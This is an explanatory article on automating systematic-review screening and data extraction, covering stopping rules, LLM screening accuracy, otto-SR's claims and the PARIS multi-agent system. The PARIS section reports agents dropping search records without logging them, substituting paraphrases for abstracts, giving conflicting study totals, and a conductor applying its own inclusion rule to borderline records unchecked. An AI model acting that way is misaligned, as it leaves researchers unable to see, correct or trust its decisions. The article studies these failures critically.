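# Automation in evidence synthesis: efficiency and researchers' control of their work

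## What a systematic review does and where judgement enters

Evidence synthesis is research that uses stated methods to find, appraise and combine existing studies on a question. The most formal kind is the systematic review, which follows a protocol written in advance and aims to find every eligible study. Guideline panels use systematic reviews to decide which treatments to recommend, and drug regulators and insurers also use them. Researchers in social policy and environmental science use much the same method.

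No doctor or official could read all the research on a treatment, and people who pick studies informally tend to pick a biased set. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) gives both as reasons for reviewing systematically. It is a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network of health researchers known for its strict review standards. The rules of a systematic review limit reviewers' discretion but still leave them much to decide. Lasserson and colleagues write that preparing a review "involves many judgements", and they ask teams to make them, as far as possible, in ways that do not depend on what the studies found.

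### The steps of a review

Suppose a team wants to know whether exercise classes prevent falls among older people who live at home. The lead author, usually an expert in the subject, settles the wording of the question. Nearly every word needs a decision, such as whether "older" starts at 60 or 65 and whether tai chi counts as exercise. Reviews of treatments usually define the question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Lasserson and colleagues want patients and other users of the review to help shape the question, since their priorities may differ from the researchers'. For example, someone who has stopped going out for fear of falling may care more about the fear than about the number of falls.

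The answers become eligibility criteria, the written rules for which studies the review includes. The team puts them in the protocol, along with its plans for searching, appraising and combining the studies. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) write in *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped* that criteria fixed in advance distinguish a systematic review from a narrative one, whose author can choose studies along the way. Otherwise, a team that already knew which trials had found a benefit could write criteria to fit them, perhaps without noticing. Fixing the criteria in advance only partly prevents this, because most review authors know some of the literature before they start. This is one reason Lasserson and colleagues want the team to include methodologists from outside the subject.

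An information specialist, generally a librarian, then turns the criteria into search terms and runs them in several databases. Memorial University Libraries' *Systematic, Scoping, and Rapid Reviews* describes the librarian developing the search with the rest of the team and handing the results to the screeners. The main choice is how wide to search. Adding "balance training" and "physiotherapy" to the falls search would bring in more eligible trials, but also thousands of irrelevant records (database entries, usually with a title, an abstract and publication details). Cochrane's rules favour a wide search. They forbid limits by language or publication status, because a study's findings can influence whether it is published and in what language.

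Screening means deciding which records meet the eligibility criteria, and it happens in two rounds. In the first, screeners read only titles and abstracts. Most exclusions are easy, such as a study of falls on hospital wards. Records are harder to judge when the abstract gives the participants' average age but no minimum, or leaves out where they lived. The screener then has to decide whether the record should be examined further. Memorial University Libraries describe screening as "often a role for students", so the least experienced members of a team may make the most decisions.

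In the second round, the team reads the full text of the articles that passed the first and settles questions the abstracts left open, such as whether a trial that recruited people from age 60, most of them well over 70, meets a criterion of 65 and over. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* bars reviewers from excluding a study merely because it reports an outcome in an unusable form, since authors may report outcomes selectively. Cochrane requires at least one explicit reason for excluding any study that a reader might reasonably expect to find in the review, but requires only the number of records for exclusions on title and abstract.

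The next step is data extraction, which means copying methods, numbers and results from the included studies into a structured form. Research assistants often do it, but it requires judgement. A falls trial may report both the share of people who fell and the number of falls per person, each at six and at twelve months, which gives four candidate results for one line of a table. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, warn that results can vary greatly with such choices and advise teams to rank the acceptable measures in the protocol. Extractors must also work out when two articles describe the same trial, or they will count its participants twice. Li and colleagues call this matching "detective work". The articles may have no author in common and may disagree about the trial's design or results.

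Somebody with training in research methods then makes, or at least checks, the risk-of-bias assessment, a judgement of how far a study's design or conduct may have distorted its result. For randomised trials, Cochrane's tool covers

- the randomisation itself,
- departures from the planned treatment,
- missing outcome data,
- the measurement of the outcome,
- the selection of which result to report.

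In the falls trials, participants know whether they attended the classes, and many trials would rely on them to report their own falls. Two competent assessors can disagree about whether this creates a low or a high risk of bias.

A statistician usually handles the synthesis, which may be a meta-analysis that pools the studies' numerical results into one estimate. The first decision is whether the studies are similar enough to pool. A ten-week tai chi course and a year of supervised strength training, for example, may be too different. The statistician and the lead author also choose the measure of effect and the statistical model, and Cochrane wants those choices in the protocol too. The team then rates its certainty in the whole body of evidence, commonly with GRADE, whose ratings run from high to very low, and the lead author draws the conclusions. The last of the ten steps in Cochrane's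 *Searching for studies* (2022), a set of training slides, is to improve and update the review, which sends the team back to the search.

### Dual independent screening

Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to carry out alone. Its standard method for selecting studies is dual independent screening, in which two people judge each record without seeing each other's decision, then settle disagreements. Cochrane requires two people for the decision to include a study, and considers a second person desirable but not mandatory for the first pass through titles and abstracts. Its reasons are that the second person catches mistakes and reduces the effect of any one person's biases.

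A second reviewer is useful even when the criteria are clear. Queen's University Library, in its guidance for review teams, quotes the US Institute of Medicine as saying that inclusion decisions can be subjective even with explicit criteria written in advance. It also cites a study in which full dual review found additional eligible studies at both rounds of screening.

Two screeners miss fewer eligible records if they work independently. Suppose each overlooks 5 in every 100 eligible records. If their errors were unrelated, both would overlook the same record only once in 400, and every other error would show up as a disagreement they could discuss. Real errors are partly related, because a badly written abstract can mislead both people, so the gain is smaller. It shrinks further if one screener sees the other's answer first and tends to go along with it. The method also requires two people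 to read every record.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Take a review whose search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible. Two measures describe how well a screener, human or software, sorts them. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that the screener includes. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that the screener excludes. A screener with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce these numbers:

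| | Screener keeps | Screener excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ineligible | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

If this screener is a piece of software, people read 1,085 records instead of 10,000. Precision is the share of kept records that are eligible, here 95 out of 1,085, or about 9%. Even at this low precision, people read about 11 records for each eligible one, compared with 100 in the original pile. Precision also depends on how rare eligible studies are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 records were eligible, the same screener would keep 950 of them and 900 others, and its precision would be 51%. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even more misleading. In the original pile, a screener that excluded every record would be right 99% of the time but would miss all the eligible studies.

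Studies of screening tools use inconsistent terms. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, a review of 222 studies of such tools, Harasgama (2026) found "sensitivity" in 50 and "recall" in 51, although both words name the same measure. Some studies instead report "work saved over sampling", which compares the screener with a person who reads records in random order. That person would have to read about 9,500 records to find 95 of the 100 eligible studies. The screener in the example reduces this to 1,085, a saving of 8,415 records, or 84% of the total.

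*How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* (Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person takes about 60 seconds to screen one record. At that rate, one person would need 167 hours to screen 10,000 records and 18 hours to screen 1,085.

Wrongly excluding an eligible study is more serious than wrongly keeping an ineligible one. People will spend time reading the 990 records wrongly kept, then discard them. But the 5 eligible studies wrongly excluded drop out of the review unnoticed, and one may be the largest trial on the question.

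### How long reviews take and what they cost

Review teams are poor at predicting how long their own work will take. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* (Bugajska, Hild and colleagues, 2025) examined 560 published reviews of animal studies. The teams had planned for a median of 6.8 months, but took 11.5 months to submit a manuscript and 16.2 to publish it. In social policy the waits can be longer. *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews* (Pan, Ge and colleagues, 2024) examined 186 reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, which does for social programmes roughly what Cochrane does for health. More than 40% came out over two years after their protocols. Delay matters because new studies keep appearing, and Pan and colleagues cite a finding that 7% of systematic reviews already showed signs of being out of date at publication.

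In *Transforming evidence synthesis*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) repeat a widely used estimate that a review takes 67 weeks and five researchers and costs about US$140,000. That estimate predates large language models. Large reviews cost more. In *Systematic review automation thematic series*, Lau (2019) estimated more than US$300,000 for a US government review with five questions and about 10,000 citations, the same size as the example above.

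A tool can cut the working time a review takes without doing much to shorten its calendar time. Abogunrin and colleagues cite a case study in which a review took 66 weeks but only 881 person-hours, or about 13 hours a week for the whole team. Much of the remaining time must have gone to waiting and other work. Screening is also not the only heavy task. A Stockholm Environment Institute summary of data on environmental reviews puts the average at about 164 full-time person-days, with data extraction and critical appraisal taking as long as title and abstract screening or longer. University at Buffalo Libraries' *Systematic Reviews in the Health Sciences* (2025) allows one to five months for both rounds of screening and one to seven for data collection.

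### From classifiers to agents

Automation of this work began with classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts from labelled examples. In 2006 Cohen and colleagues trained one on reviewers' past decisions and proposed scoring it by work saved over sampling. Screening tools such as Abstrackr and Rayyan followed, and Cochrane began using a classifier that picks out randomised trials. By 2019, when Marshall and Wallace published *Toward systematic review automation*, a practical guide, developers had proposed or used automation for most steps of a review, but practitioners often did not know how the tools worked or when to avoid them. Use spread anyway. In a 2022 survey cited in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026), 89% of 253 reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers had tried an automation tool. From about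 2021 researchers increasingly turned to BERT, a type of language model that they adapt to one task with further examples. Large language models (LLMs) came next. They are trained on text and follow written instructions, so a reviewer can type in the eligibility criteria instead of first labelling hundreds of records. Harasgama's review covered 222 studies going back to 2021, more than half of them from 2024. About 62% of the 222 dealt with title and abstract screening and 26% with data extraction. The most recent systems are agents, in which an LLM carries out a chain of steps, such as searching, screening and extracting, with little human instruction. They had few predecessors. Among 61 studies of automated meta-analysis published up to August 2024, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak found only one that attempted the whole process.

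### Efficiency and researcher agency

Efficiency here refers to how much human time and money a review of a given quality requires. Researcher agency is a researcher's power to set the question and criteria, understand the decisions made under them, and change those decisions. The two are often compatible. For example, software that removes duplicate records saves hours without reducing anyone's control of the review.

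Efficiency and researchers' control conflict in screening, because automation saves time by letting researchers skip records, and reading records is how they know and control what their review contains. A person who reads through the falls records learns that some trials call their classes "postural training", or that the criteria don't cover sheltered housing, and can correct the search or the criteria while there is still time. A team that reads only the 1,085 kept records learns less of this and has no easy way to find the 5 studies it lost. If it read a random sample of 500 of the 8,915 excluded records, the chance that the sample contained none of the 5 would be about three in four.

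Even in a manual review, the lead author does not see every record. In a large review, the lead author may leave most of the 10,000 records to students, and the published report gives only the total number excluded in the first round. But the lead author can ask a student why a trial was excluded and put it back, and where two people screened the same records, their disagreements show which criteria are unclear. If software replaces the student, the lead author's control depends on whether the team can still find out why a trial was excluded and reverse the decision, and on whether anyone still has a reason to check.

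## How software makes or shapes screening decisions

In active learning, a person screens some of the records, and the software uses those decisions as examples of what to look for. An LLM instead follows written instructions, in the form of a prompt based on the eligibility criteria. With either method, a team can make every decision itself or leave most of them to the software.

### Active learning

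Active learning changes the order in which people read. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), which describes a browser-based screening tool, breaks the cycle into four steps:

1. The reviewer labels a small set of records, some relevant and some irrelevant.
2. A classifier trains on those labels and estimates how likely each remaining record is to be relevant.
3. The reviewer reads from the top of the list, where the likeliest records are.
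4. After each new decision, the classifier retrains and the order changes.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the reviewer stops. The plugin copies the default method of ASReview, a widely used open-source program. This method treats a record as a collection of words and gives extra weight to words that few other records contain. ASReview needs only one relevant and one irrelevant record to start. The choice of these two records affects the order of the rest, so *Comparing the performance of narrow vs. broad search strategies* ran each of its ASReview simulations ten times.

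Suppose the first relevant records in the falls review all concern tai chi. The classifier moves other tai chi trials up the list, while trials of "postural training" may stay near the bottom until someone reaches one and labels it. In *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern from early experiments. Relevant records often stopped appearing for a while and then resumed, perhaps because the classifier had reached a new cluster of them. A larger random sample at the start seemed to help, and they settled on 500 records. They then simulated the screening of 81 datasets. In the median simulation, the reader found 99% of the relevant records after reading 49% of the dataset.

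### When to stop reading

Screening records in a better order saves work only if the team stops before the end, but a team in the middle of a real review cannot tell when it has found 99% of the relevant records. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* explains that recall, the usual word for sensitivity in this literature, depends on how many relevant records exist, which nobody knows until someone has read every record.

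Many teams stop screening after a fixed run of irrelevant records, such as 50 in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested this rule on 21 datasets and found that it missed a 95% recall target in 39% of cases. One reason is that a large set of unread records can contain many relevant ones even when the proportion is low. Estimating the total from a random sample at the start works no better. If 500 of 20,000 records are relevant, the estimate from a sample of 1,000 is so low 48% of the time that the team stops too early, and so high 29% of the time that the team never stops.

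Their own rule is a statistical test that the team runs partway through screening. Suppose the team has read 3,000 of its 10,000 records in ranked order and found 97 eligible ones. It wants to know whether it has found at least 95% of the eligible records in the full set.

1. The team states the hypothesis it hopes to reject, that recall is below 95%. With 97 found, this means that at least 6 eligible records remain among the 7,000 unread, because 97 out of 103 is about 94%, while 97 out of 102 is just over 95%.
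2. It abandons the ranking and reads unread records in random order.
3. It calculates how likely it would be to find so few eligible records if 6 had remained. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the answer. If the team has drawn n records and found none eligible, the probability is close to (1 − n/7,000)⁶.
4. Once the probability falls below 5%, the team rejects the hypothesis and stops.

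In this example, the team can stop after reading about 2,750 random records if none of them is eligible. It has then read 5,750 records and can skip the other 4,250. If one of the random records is eligible, the team has found 98 eligible records and must rule out that the 7,000 contained 7 or more. That takes a random sample of over 3,600.

The procedure guarantees that a team whose recall is still below 95% would wrongly stop no more than about 5% of the time. This limit holds however badly the classifier ranked the records, although a poor ranking makes screening take longer. The guarantee applies only to records that the search found, and it depends on the screeners having labelled them correctly. A team that recalculates after every record also gets many chances to stop by luck, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not formally correct for this. It mattered little in their simulations,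 where the rule missed its target in 3.29% of cases.

However, the rule saved only 15% of the reading on average. A variant that treats the latest ranked records as if they were a random sample saved 17%. Savings are smallest where eligible records are rare. In one dataset, the simulated reader had found 45 of 47 relevant papers with 5,029 records unread, and then had to rule out that 3 relevant papers were left among those records.

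Repke and colleagues later compared 15 stopping methods. Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's statistical rule never stopped short of its recall target. Stopping after a fixed number of consecutive irrelevant records found an average of 34% of the relevant ones. With a 95% target, people using the statistical rule still had to read about a third of the records that remained after they had reached the target. Müller-Hansen co-authored the comparison, and the conflict of interest is declared in the paper. The code and simulation data are public.

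Few teams can easily apply a statistical stopping rule. Of the major tools that Repke and colleagues list, including Covidence, EPPI-Reviewer and Rayyan, only NACSOS has one built in, although the newer TiAb plugin also offers Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* counted 96 published reviews that had excluded records automatically. Of these, 57 did not state when they stopped screening, and only seven discussed the bias or other limitations that might result.

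Two papers from June 2026 question the recall target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) objects that the target counts every relevant study equally, although a large, good trial affects the conclusion far more than a small one. It proposes stopping when the evidence already collected is enough for the decision. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes rules that also account for the decision-maker's costs and attitude to risk. Both approaches could spare reviewers from reading studies that would not change the answer. But they seem to work only if the unread studies resemble those already read, and a classifier tends to put unusually worded studies last.

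### Screening with a prompt

An LLM can screen without any labelled records, but a team needs some to find out whether its prompt works. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (Homiar, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a review of treating anhedonia, the loss of pleasure common in depression, with drugs that act on dopamine. The team turned each eligibility criterion into a true-or-false question for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One question was whether the abstract did *not* report a study of people with depression, so a "true" answer showed the reviewers which criterion the record had failed.

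People had already screened all the records, so the researchers could compare the model's answers with human decisions. They tried the prompts on 50 records at a time and rewrote them until the model found every relevant record or stopped improving. Some revisions spelled out things a psychiatrist would take for granted. For example, the researchers added the names of two antidepressants, phenelzine and imipramine, to the question about drugs, and the words "including chronic depression" to the question about participants. Testing and rewriting the prompts took three months and used 1,045 records.

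The researchers set aside the other 11,939 records for testing, because a prompt fitted to particular records will look better on those records than on new ones. In the test, the final prompts excluded none of the studies that the review eventually included, but did exclude 25 records that people had wanted to read in full.

Other prompts give the model an option for uncertain cases. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) asked for "include", "exclude" or, in case of doubt, "full-text assessment", with a reason of at most one sentence. The reason given for excluding one record was that the trial tested gene therapy and not the bone-marrow cells the review was about. A reviewer can check such a reason against the abstract in seconds.

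### What changes a model's decisions

The wording of a prompt can greatly change screening results. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, tested 515 prompts on three models and four published reviews. Average recall ranged from 35.6% to 98.8% depending on the prompt. But a prompt can achieve high recall by letting nearly every paper through, and average specificity was as low as 4.6%. Prompts that included the review's selection criteria scored better on a measure that combines recall and precision, while shorter, less detailed prompts had higher recall. The three models were open models that are now about two years old, so the range may be narrower with current ones.

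A model's screening decisions depend on the information it receives about a paper as well as on its instructions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) found that 12 models made worse decisions when they had only titles and keywords. Adding titles or keywords to the abstract made no reliable difference.

Teams often paste many records into one request, and the size of the batch can affect the decisions. Fagerberg and colleagues gave four models records from a review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks, in batches of 1 to 790. The sensitivity of GPT-5 mini fell from 0.88 with 200 records to 0.48 with 400, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached 0.98 with all 790. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with single records (0.85) than with batches of 200 (0.98). With batches of 100, all four models had sensitivities between 0.95 and 1.00.

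In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) gave the models a harder task, screening records for a review of the social meaning of gaze. Many papers mention eye movements without studying what they mean to other people. GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of the known eligible records when it received 1,131 records in files of about 100, and 66.8% when it received them all at once. Gemini 3 showed a similar drop. The study was not designed to isolate batch size as the cause. The worse output still looked complete, so a team using a chat window would have seen nothing wrong with it.

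The same prompt can also give different answers from one run to the next. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice in the same way. The two runs found almost the same share of eligible records but differed on 94 records, 29 of which were eligible. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised recall to about 87%. Hida and colleagues saw variation even with the "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, at zero. They attribute it partly to rounding errors and to the way computers divide work among processors.

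Homiar and colleagues found much less variation. They ran their prompts ten times on each of 73 records that were ultimately included, and one of the 730 runs wrongly excluded a record. Their more concrete criteria and the months they spent refining the questions probably explain much of the difference.

Asking several different models may help more than asking one model repeatedly, though the evidence comes from data extraction rather than screening. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports 89.2% agreement with reviewers after five runs of one model and 93.3% after a vote among five runs spread over different models.

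In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) accepted a screening decision only if three models from different companies all agreed, a stricter rule than a majority vote. People decided the rest. Three reviewers first screened 471 records to provide a standard, and the team revised its prompt 22 times. The models then agreed on 1,647 of the other 2,043 records (81%), which one person also read as a check. Across both sets, the models agreed on 2,049 records and wrongly excluded 2 of the 237 relevant ones among them.

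That figure somewhat overstates the models' accuracy, because records on which three models agree tend to be the easy ones. On an older dataset that Hilkenmeier and colleagues reanalysed, three models agreed on only 57% of records and wrongly kept many irrelevant ones. Under their workflow, a team returns to manual screening in such a case.

Agreement among models also depends on the criterion. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports more agreement on exclusion criteria (0.87, where 1 is perfect) than on inclusion criteria (0.78). Models agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper was in English. Three models can also agree because they share a misreading, as two people can.

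### Four arrangements of person and tool

A team can use the same model in very different ways, and the arrangement determines which records no person reads.

| Arrangement | What the researcher sees | What nobody reads | Where a wrong exclusion could still turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool orders the records | Records from the top of the list down to the stopping point | Everything below the stopping point | A random sample of the unread records |
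| The tool suggests and a person decides | Every record, with a suggestion and perhaps a reason | Nothing, if the person opens every record | The person's own reading of the record |
| The tool acts as second reviewer | Every record, without the tool's answer; then the disagreements | Nothing, but only one person reads the records on which person and tool agree | A disagreement between person and tool |
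| The tool decides alone | The records it keeps and, at best, a log of the others | Every record it excludes | A sample from the log, or the reference lists of included studies |

When a tool only ranks the records, a person makes every exclusion up to the point where the team stops reading. A team that reads to the end misses no records because of the ranking. If it stops earlier, there are no human decisions to inspect for the remaining records, only the low rank the tool gave them, usually without a reason that a reviewer could dispute.

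When a tool suggests which records to include, a screener short of time may open only those marked "include". The tool then excludes the rest on its own, although a person is nominally making every decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it, can have much the same effect even if the screener opens every record.

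A tool can replace a second reviewer only if the person decides before seeing its answer. Hilkenmeier and colleagues had a research assistant screen the 396 records on which their three models had not all agreed, without seeing the models' labels. The team then compared the assistant's decisions with the models' majority vote. The two conflicted on 120 records, which went to a subject expert. Reviews with vaguer criteria will also produce many conflicts. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 and the lead reviewer disagreed on 29% of records, about as often as the lead reviewer and a team of student assistants did (27%).

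A tool that makes screening decisions alone saves the most reading but leaves the fewest chances to find a mistake. Hilkenmeier and colleagues found the two wrong exclusions in their study only because someone read the 1,647 records anyway. They advise against routinely reading them because it cancels much of the saving. A team following their workflow would therefore normally never learn of such errors in its own review.

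This gap can remain even when several screeners share the decision. In the gaze review, two humans and two LLMs screened the records, and a record went on to full-text reading if any of them kept it. All four rejected 209 records, which nobody read in full. Some of these may have been eligible, so every screener's true recall could be lower than reported.

### PARIS, a chain of agents

Multi-agent systems join many such steps. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces a draft manuscript from a one-sentence research goal. An LLM called the conductor starts 15 specialised agents in a fixed order. One turns the goal into search concepts, another queries the databases, and a third, the curator, screens the results. Later agents analyse the collection, write the draft and review it. Each agent writes its results to a file, which the conductor checks before starting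 the next agent.

PARIS should stop three times so that the researcher can decide on borderline records, judge whether the collection is good enough, and approve the outline. Its curator scores each record from 0 to 10 and gives a one-sentence reason. By default, it accepts records that score 4 or higher and sends the researcher those that score 3, plus any that score 4 on an ambiguous abstract. It therefore decides clear cases itself and makes suggestions on doubtful ones.

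Cruz and colleagues ran the system on two topics. The first run, on AI chatbots and university students' learning, screened 388 records and marked 72 as borderline. The researcher told the conductor to decide those too. The conductor wrote its own inclusion rule and departed from the curator's recommendation in 15 of the 72 cases. The files record this, but PARIS treats such a decision the same as one made by a person. In the second run, on methods for automating reviews, the researcher decided the seven borderline records and overruled the curator on three.

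In the second run, the errors began earlier, at the search step. The search agent captured only the first five or six results of most queries and dropped records it classified as off-topic without logging them. It also saved one-sentence paraphrases in place of abstracts, which the curator used for screening. A person reviewing the curator's decisions could not have found the missing records. Later, four files gave different totals for the included studies (114, 117, 123 and 125), and two accepted records disappeared between steps. The reviewing agent did not detect the conflicting totals.

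Cruz and colleagues found these faults by going through the files themselves. The conductor had checked that the files existed, but not that the agents had followed their instructions. Nobody has yet compared PARIS with an independent human review, and each topic had a single run, so the two cases show how such a chain can fail but not how often. The developers want to move searching and counting into ordinary code, which runs the same way each time. They also propose that the system stop unless a person has written an approval file. This would prevent the conductor from approving its own choices, although a researcher could still sign the file without reading the records.

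## How fast and how accurate automated reviewing is

The accuracy of an automated tool is hard to judge without knowing how often people make mistakes in the same work.

### Human error rates

*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2020) examined reviews from a US evidence centre that used dual independent screening. It compared 86 reviewers' decisions on abstracts with the final lists of included studies, and about 11% of the decisions conflicted with those lists. This figure combines wrong exclusions with wrong inclusions, and many of the "wrong" inclusions may have been sensible, since reviewers should keep an unclear abstract even if the full text later turns out to be ineligible. However, the figure leaves out every eligible study that both reviewers excluded, because those studies never reached the final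 lists.

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner et al., 2020), a randomised trial, directly measured how often screeners wrongly excluded relevant studies. Single screeners missed 13% of them, and pairs missed about 3%. If the two screeners' errors had been independent, pairs would have missed less than 2%.

People also make mistakes in data extraction. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of extracted data items contain errors. Most are minor, such as rounding mistakes, but some are more serious.

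### otto-SR

In June 2025, a team led by Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, reported that its software, otto-SR, had clearly outperformed people at both screening and data extraction (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*). A user uploads the records from a search, and three models released in early 2025 process them. According to the project page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the articles into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and full texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data.

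The current version of the preprint reports four phases of testing:

| Phase | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement with the reference of 0.74 to 0.98 | No separate human group |
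| Reproducing and updating reviews | 146,276 records from 12 Cochrane reviews | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies in the original reviews |

At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 records and 100 were eligible, the software would miss about 3 eligible studies and the people would miss about 18. Each would also keep about 200 ineligible records.

In the third phase, agreement was 0.98 on Cochrane's tool for randomised trials but only 0.74 on QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. These scores are from a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement and counts near misses as partial agreement.

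In the fourth phase, the team ran otto-SR on a whole issue of Cochrane reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. After the team added the studies otto-SR had found, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. The 2025 abstract reported that the work took two days, equated this to "approximately 12 work-years" of human effort, and called the performance "superhuman".

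### How far the otto-SR results hold up

The study scored screening against the original review teams' decisions after full-text reading. otto-SR outperformed a different group of people, whom Cao and colleagues describe as graduate-level researchers. Their 81.7% therefore shows how well newcomers to a review reproduced the original team's decisions. The original teams might have been more consistent, because they had written the criteria and could discuss borderline studies among themselves.

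A sensitivity of 81.7% is also low for a pair of screeners, given that pairs in the 2020 trial found about 97% of relevant studies. Part of the gap may arise because the trial covered only abstract screening, whereas the otto-SR comparison seems to cover both abstract and full-text screening. A pair that kept 90% of the eligible studies in each of two rounds would end up with 81% of them.

A tool can look better or worse than people depending on the human baseline chosen. Elicit, which sells a rival tool, reports 97% sensitivity for its abstract screening, almost the same as otto-SR's figure. But it compares this with human pairs who achieve 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity, the trial's rounded results. A tool with 97% sensitivity misses slightly more eligible studies than those pairs do but wrongly keeps far fewer records. It finds 15 percentage points more of the eligible studies than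 the human baseline used for otto-SR.

The reference standard for data extraction is stronger. Adjudicators judged the original reviews' extractions without knowing where they came from, and Cao and colleagues built the reference from those decisions rather than assuming that the reviews were right. The human accuracy of 79.7% is also fairly close to the 85% implied by the error rate that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite, although studies define extraction errors differently.

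In the fourth phase, two reviewers examined every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews, and the new meta-analyses used the software's output only after two people had verified it. The changes in statistical significance therefore reflect the work of both software and people. An update also picks up studies published since the original search, so the Cochrane authors did not necessarily overlook all of the extra studies. The 2025 abstract describes a median of two per review as "likely missed".

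The counts do not all agree either. Another page on the project lists 54 additional eligible studies, but the totals of 114 and 64 imply 50. The same page reports that otto-SR found all 64 original studies, but the abstract gives the upper quartile of wrong exclusions as 0.25, which means otto-SR wrongly excluded an eligible study from at least one review.

The claim about work-years holds only if each review takes one person a full year of work. Reviews often take more than a year to finish, and the project page gives a figure of over 16 months, but most of that is not working time. A case study cited by Abogunrin and colleagues puts a review at 881 person-hours, so 12 reviews would take about six work-years. At the Stockholm Environment Institute's average of 164 days each, they would take about nine. Both totals cover the whole review, including framing the question, designing the search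 and writing the report, whereas otto-SR started from reviews for which Cochrane's review teams had already settled the question and criteria.

This last point was also the main published objection. Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, reproduces part of a Nature news story in which Justin Clark of Bond University said that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review". Clark said it left out tasks including the design, search, risk-of-bias assessment, analysis and writing. He expected that software would be able to add new studies to existing reviews within a couple of years, but thought that generating a review from scratch would take longer.

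The preprint's current version adds the tests of risk-of-bias assessment, which partly address Clark's point. It no longer includes the figures of two days and 12 work-years or the word "superhuman", all of which were still in the abstract that Cao presented at a health economics conference in May 2026.

Outsiders have had little chance to test otto-SR. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, describes it as unreleased as of 2026, and the page's author had no access to the tool and so could not assess it. The evidence for otto-SR's accuracy therefore comes from the people who built it. The screening result is still impressive, because the test was large and the models used are now well behind the best available. It shows that software can apply another team's criteria more consistently than some trained people can, but it does not establish that otto-SR would outperform an experienced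 team on a new question.

### Results from other tools

Other studies have found lower or more variable sensitivity. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) tested three models on five reviews by a department in Bangkok. They developed each prompt on only five studies and aimed for 100% recall, even if that meant extra reading. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) used two of Meta's Llama models to screen for their own review and checked them against human decisions on 150 records.

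| Model | Study | Recall on titles and abstracts | Recall on full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | Looareesuwan and colleagues | 90–100% | 83–100% |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Looareesuwan and colleagues | 90–100% | 93–100% |
| Qwen 2.5 (September 2024) | Looareesuwan and colleagues | 77–89% | 67–90% |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | Wang and colleagues | 80% | Not tested |
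| Llama 3.3 (December 2024) | Wang and colleagues | 67.5% | Not tested |

The full-text figures in the table are better than a team would get in practice. Looareesuwan and colleagues put the eligible studies that a model had missed in the first round back into the second, to test each round separately. In a real review, those studies would already have been excluded, so a model that kept 90% of eligible studies in the first round and 83% of those in the second would finish with 75%.

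Wang and colleagues used two models and had people settle conflicts between them and check records on which either model stated less than 80% confidence. This arrangement misses an eligible study only when both models confidently reject it. It is unclear how often that happened, partly because the 150 test records were unlike the full set of 1,888. People judged 53% of the test records relevant, but only 21% of the full set went on to full-text review.

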